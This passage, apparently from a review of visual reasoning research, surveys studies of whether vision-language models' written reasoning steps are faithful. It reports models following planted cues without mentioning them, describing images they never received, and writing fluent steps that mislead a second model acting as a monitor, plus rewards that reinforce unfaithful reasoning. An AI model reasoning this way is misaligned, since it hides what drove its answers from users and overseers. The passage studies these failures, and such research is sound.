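*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) comes closer to natural conditions by identifying 124 misleading correlations in real-world VQA tasks. The best model tested answered only 37.1% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of such correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement extended to kinds of correlation that were not in the fine-tuning data. The researchers suggest that the model learned to consider more of the scene. It might instead have learned to distrust the most obvious answer, as models did on VQA-CP, and the fine-tuning did reduce overall performance somewhat.

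## Evidence from the reasoning that models write out

Many current vision-language models write out reasoning before they answer. Asked whether the banana is the same colour as the apple on the right, a model may write that the banana is green, that the apple on the right is green, and that the colours therefore match. These steps resemble the find, filter and compare operations in the procedural definition of reasoning, but they are a direct record of those operations only if they are true of the image, support the answer, and produced it.

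Steps can meet the first two conditions but fail the third. Suppose the banana and the apple are both green, so the steps are true and the answer "yes" follows from them. Suppose also that "yes" was the usual answer to such questions in training, and that the question's wording alone determined the model's answer before it wrote any steps. The steps then had no effect on the answer, but nobody could tell this by reading them. If a researcher changed the first step to "the banana is yellow" and let the model finish, it would still answer "yes".

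### Steps about images that are not there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray, without supplying the images. On average, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described details of the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

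They also trained a small text-only language model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. The model could not receive images, so a model can give a right answer with convincing visual steps without seeing the image.

These results don't show that models ignore the images they do receive, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim this. A question about "this chest X-ray" implies that there is one, which may lead a model to respond as if it had received one.

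Models do much the same with images that don't fit the question. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on 19,004 samples in which the image was related to the question, unrelated or blank. The models gave confident answers without relevant visual evidence 57.3% to 75.0% of the time. Adding a separate check that withholds the answer when the image doesn't fit the question cut the rate to 7.5%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) instead trained a model to refuse. This eliminated the problem for blank images, but errors remained when the image was of the right kind but not the one the question was about. The model also refused some valid images. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because another patient's X-ray often contains nothing to show that it is the wrong one.

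### Grading the steps as well as the answer

Several benchmarks now grade a model's reasoning steps. *Beyond Final Answers* (Barrios and Jin, 2026) introduces CRYSTAL, a set of 6,372 questions with an average of 11.6 reference steps each. Four models wrote candidate steps, software merged the similar ones, and a fifth model and a human annotator checked the results. To grade a model, CRYSTAL uses a sentence encoder to turn the model's steps and the reference steps into vectors, pairs them off, and counts a pair as a match if its cosine similarity is at least 0.35. Precision is the share of the model's steps that have a match, recall is the share of the reference steps that do, and F1 combines the two.

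| Model | Correct answers | Steps written | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 5.3 | 0.925 | 0.479 | 0.612 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | 7.6 | 0.978 | 0.669 | 0.773 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 17.1 | 0.701 | 0.765 | 0.673 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 28.7% | 5.7 | 0.878 | 0.506 | 0.618 |
| LLaVA-v1.6, 7B | 24.7% | 3.9 | 0.961 | 0.370 | 0.512 |

Barrios and Jin tested 20 models and found that precision was well above recall in 19 of them, a pattern they call cherry-picking. But a model that writes 5.3 steps can match only about 46% of 11.6 reference steps, even if every step is good. GPT-5's recall is about that high, so it mostly reflects how few steps the model wrote.

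The high precision is also hard to interpret. LLaVA's steps nearly always matched a reference step, yet three quarters of its answers were wrong. The matching is probably too lenient, since a step that says "larger" could match one that says "smaller" if the rest of the wording is the same, though LLaVA's reasoning may also often have gone wrong only at the end. Some bad reasoning does score low. In one example, LLaVA correctly chose the middle of three game consoles as the smallest after writing that it was larger than the others, and this reasoning received an F1 of only 0.15.

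*MM-THEBench* (2026) found the opposite pattern in models that write long reasoning before answering. Their precision was only 17% to 26% and recall was 41% to 58%, although most steps contained no invented details. Repetition and double-checking lower precision without making any step false, so the difference between the two benchmarks may come largely from how much the models wrote.

*Journey Before Destination* (2025) compares only the perception steps with the image, because a step such as "so the colours match" is an inference from earlier steps. It gives examples of correct answers that follow false perception steps and wrong answers that follow true ones. *V-REX* (2025) objects that step grading often relies on the judgement of other language models, and instead breaks each task into smaller questions. Even perfect grading could not show whether the steps produced the answer, because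 a model could still write every reference step if its answer was already fixed.

### Whether the steps mention what changed the answer

One way to investigate this is to plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the model's reasoning steps mention it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) did this with 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. The cues were either in the text, such as a hint or asterisks around an option, or in the image, such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object. Each question had one version in which the cue favoured the right answer and another in which it favoured the wrong one. When a model got only the first version right, GPT-4.1 judged whether the model's steps gave the cue as a reason.

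The twelve models included ordinary instruction-following models, models trained on examples of reasoning, and models trained by reinforcement learning. The first two kinds hardly ever mentioned the cue, however much it affected their accuracy. The models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it much more often, but less for image cues than for text cues, and almost never for the thickness of a box. In some cases the written reasoning contradicted the answer. One model wrote that a refrigerator looked more distant than a door, then answered that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when the cue favoured the wrong answer, so they may reveal an influence that the reasoning doesn't mention.

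Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested two regularities that models had picked up in training. In CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, blond hair is more common among women. In Waterbirds, the models had to tell land birds from water birds, sometimes against a misleading background. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when gender or background pointed to the wrong answer, and how often the models cited that cue as a reason in their written steps.

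| Model | Hair colour: fall | Steps cite gender | Type of bird: fall | Steps cite background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2V, 11B | 6 | 0% | 48 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72B | 10 | 0% | 23 | 88% |
| o4-mini | 7 | 0% | 11 | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 0% | 7 | 70% |

The size of the effect does not explain the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about as much accuracy on hair colour as on birds, but its written steps cited the background and not gender. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable, as with water behind a bird. If so, written steps are least informative about unreasonable biases, which people would most want to know about. However, accuracy on hair colour fell only slightly, so gender probably changed few answers, and even faithful steps would rarely have cited it.

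Mentioning a cue doesn't stop a model from following it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 50 scenes of coloured polygons, using questions it had answered correctly without cues. When marks in the image favoured a wrong answer, the model gave that answer for 44 scenes, and in 40 of these its written reasoning did not mention the marks. When a written hint also favoured the wrong answer, the model gave it for 49 scenes, and its reasoning mentioned at least one cue in 43 of them. In 35 of those 43, it mentioned only the hint, although the marks alone had misled the model on most scenes.

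Asking the model to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues did not reliably help. On 40 of the polygon scenes, this request reduced the number of unmentioned cues from six to zero, but the model still answered 39 of them wrong. Smaller tests of newer models gave mixed results. GPT-6 Luna followed the cues on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity and never mentioned them. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite followed them on 20 of 42 polygon scenes and always mentioned them. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them on two of 49 photographs with recoloured objects.

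Outside an experiment, a reader usually doesn't know which cue to look for. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) added misleading written hints to mathematics problems that appeared entirely in the image, then had a second model read the reasoning steps. When the second model was told that there might be a hint, it detected the hint's influence more easily in models trained to reason, which often mentioned the hint. When it was asked only whether the answer came from the text or the image, it did worse on those models, because their long, fluent steps made the hinted answer look as if it came from the diagram.

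*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) plants no cue. It uses an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, and measures the shift in the model's answer probabilities,

½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|,

where pₖ and qₖ are the probabilities of answer k before and after the edit. If "hiking" falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and "shopping" rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the shift is 0.3. Faithful steps should mention the object more often when removing it causes a larger shift. Across eight open models and about 5,300 pairs of images, the correlation between the two averaged only 0.200 on one dataset and 0.129 on the other.

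The correlations were higher for explanations written after the answer, at 0.303 and 0.264. Such an explanation cannot have produced the answer, but it can still correctly describe what did. Noise may also explain part of the difference. When the editor redrew 500 images without removing anything, Qwen3.5-9B's answers shifted by an average of 0.079 if it wrote steps first and 0.035 if it answered first. Removing an object added about 0.06 to the shift in both cases. Writing steps first therefore made the answers less stable for reasons unrelated to the object, which would lower the correlation even if the steps were as faithful as the explanations written afterward.

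### What a reward for correct answers teaches

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers without making its reasoning steps depend more on the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, the model writes five responses to each question. Each response earns half a point for a correct answer and half a point for the required format, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose all five responses to the banana question have the right format and three have the right answer. The average is 0.8, and each correct response scores 0.2 above it. Training reinforces all three equally, even if only one is based on the colours in the picture and the other two on invented colours. If guesses are right as often as answers based on the image, the reward does not favour using the image.

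This is why training on grey images, described earlier, could produce much of the usual gain. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) found similar gains from training without images on physics questions that need them, and the gains shrank as the researchers deleted text from the training questions. Images helped more on some tests than on others. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 21.2 points on one benchmark after training with images and 19.1 without them, but on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, it gained 9.6 points with images and 3.9 without. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that even training with mismatched images improved accuracy.

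Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, found that rewarding correct answers made a model's reasoning and answer inconsistent more often. When they ranked the correct responses to each question and gave more reward to the better-reasoned ones, a measure of accuracy that also accounts for the reliability of the reasoning rose from 47.4% to 54.7%. Barrios and Jin gave correct answers a bonus that grew with the match between the model's steps and the reference steps, which raised the step score by 32%. Both methods reward the quality of the steps rather than their role in producing the answer.

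Long reasoning may also make a model perceive the image less accurately. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's perception score fell towards 0.5, the level of random guessing, as its reasoning went on. After training designed to prevent this, the score stayed at about 0.9. Long training had a similar effect in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, which is the "grounding corrosion" described earlier. A smaller model's accuracy at locating named points in plots fell from 45.5% to about 41%, even as its benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%.

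The same study also found good evidence that a reward for correct answers can teach a model to use images if guessing rarely works. The researchers made plots of labelled points and asked, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. They paired each plot with another that differed in one relevant fact, such as the position of that point. Without the images, the untrained model answered only 0.3% of the training questions correctly. After training on plots of 8 and 12 points, its accuracy on new plots of 20 points rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training on grey images produced almost none of this gain, and replacing the test images with grey ones reduced accuracy to zero. The reward was the ordinary one for a correct answer in the right format, so the improvement came from the choice of questions. These results show that the answers depended on the image, but the researchers did not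 reward or test the written steps separately.

### Testing whether the answer needs the steps

On hard problems, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a transformer can carry out only a limited number of successive operations before it writes the next token, so a longer calculation has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) studies difficult tasks because on easy ones the steps may rationalise an answer the model could have given without them.

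This is a strong reason to expect some written steps to matter, but it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. It also depends only on the length of a calculation, so it doesn't show whether the inputs came from the image. A model could guess an angle instead of reading it from a diagram, then need ten written steps to calculate the area. Many VQA questions, such as what colour a banana is, also need no long calculation.

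Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested whether 18 models needed their written reasoning by cutting it short and asking for an answer after each part. On MathVerse, models trained to reason became steadily more accurate with more of their steps, while the accuracy of the others changed little. On ScienceQA, an easier set of science questions, most models did almost as well with very few steps as with all of them. A model that doesn't need the steps isn't necessarily guessing, however, since it may have worked out the answer from the image before writing anything.

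They also measured how often the steps corrected a wrong first answer, minus how often they overturned a right one:

net gain = (share of wrong answers corrected) − (share of right answers overturned).

If the steps correct 10 of 40 wrong answers and overturn 3 of 60 right ones, the net gain is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. For the Qwen3-VL models trained to reason, the net gain was highest when the text described the problem fully and lowest when everything was in the image. Their steps evidently helped more with using written information than with correcting a misread diagram. The reasoning-trained InternVL3.5 models did not show this pattern.

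*Be Faithful When Response* (2026) removes one reasoning step at a time and counts how often a correct answer becomes wrong. It treats any count above zero as evidence that the steps matter. Some answers will change by chance, so this test is too generous unless the researchers also ask the model again with nothing removed.

Replacing the reasoning steps can show which part of them affects the answer. Rahimiakbar and colleagues used 50 photographs with misleading cues and placed different texts before Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer.

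| Text placed before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The model's reasoning with the cues present | 3 |
| Its reasoning without the cues | 30 |
| Only the answer it had given without the cues | 38 |
| Its reasoning without the cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

The jump from 3 to 30 seems to have come from the model copying the answer it found in the text, rather than from good reasoning overcoming the cues. The bare answer worked better than the full reasoning, and the reasoning was almost useless once the answer was removed. But removing the answer left mostly general remarks about how to approach the question, so the experiment doesn't show that detailed visual steps would be useless too.

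Balasubramanian and colleagues avoided such tests for two reasons. Edited steps are unlike anything the model would normally write, and some hidden factor may shape both the steps and the answer. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. If a researcher inserts the false step "the banana is yellow", a model that checks the picture again should ignore it and still answer "yes", just as the model in the opening example whose steps had no effect would. Withholding the picture after the model writes its steps would help separate the two cases.

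Some models include pieces of the image in their reasoning. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) altered the visual and written parts of this reasoning separately. The answers hardly changed when the visual parts were wrong but changed considerably when the text was. The researchers attribute this to a reward that required visual parts but did not check whether they were correct. The crops in *VisualNeedle*, described earlier, did affect the answers, probably because a crop matters more when it shows something the model could not make out in the full picture. In models that reason by generating images or video, *VBVR-Pro* (2026) found that disturbing the intermediate pictures did more damage than removing or falsifying the accompanying text.
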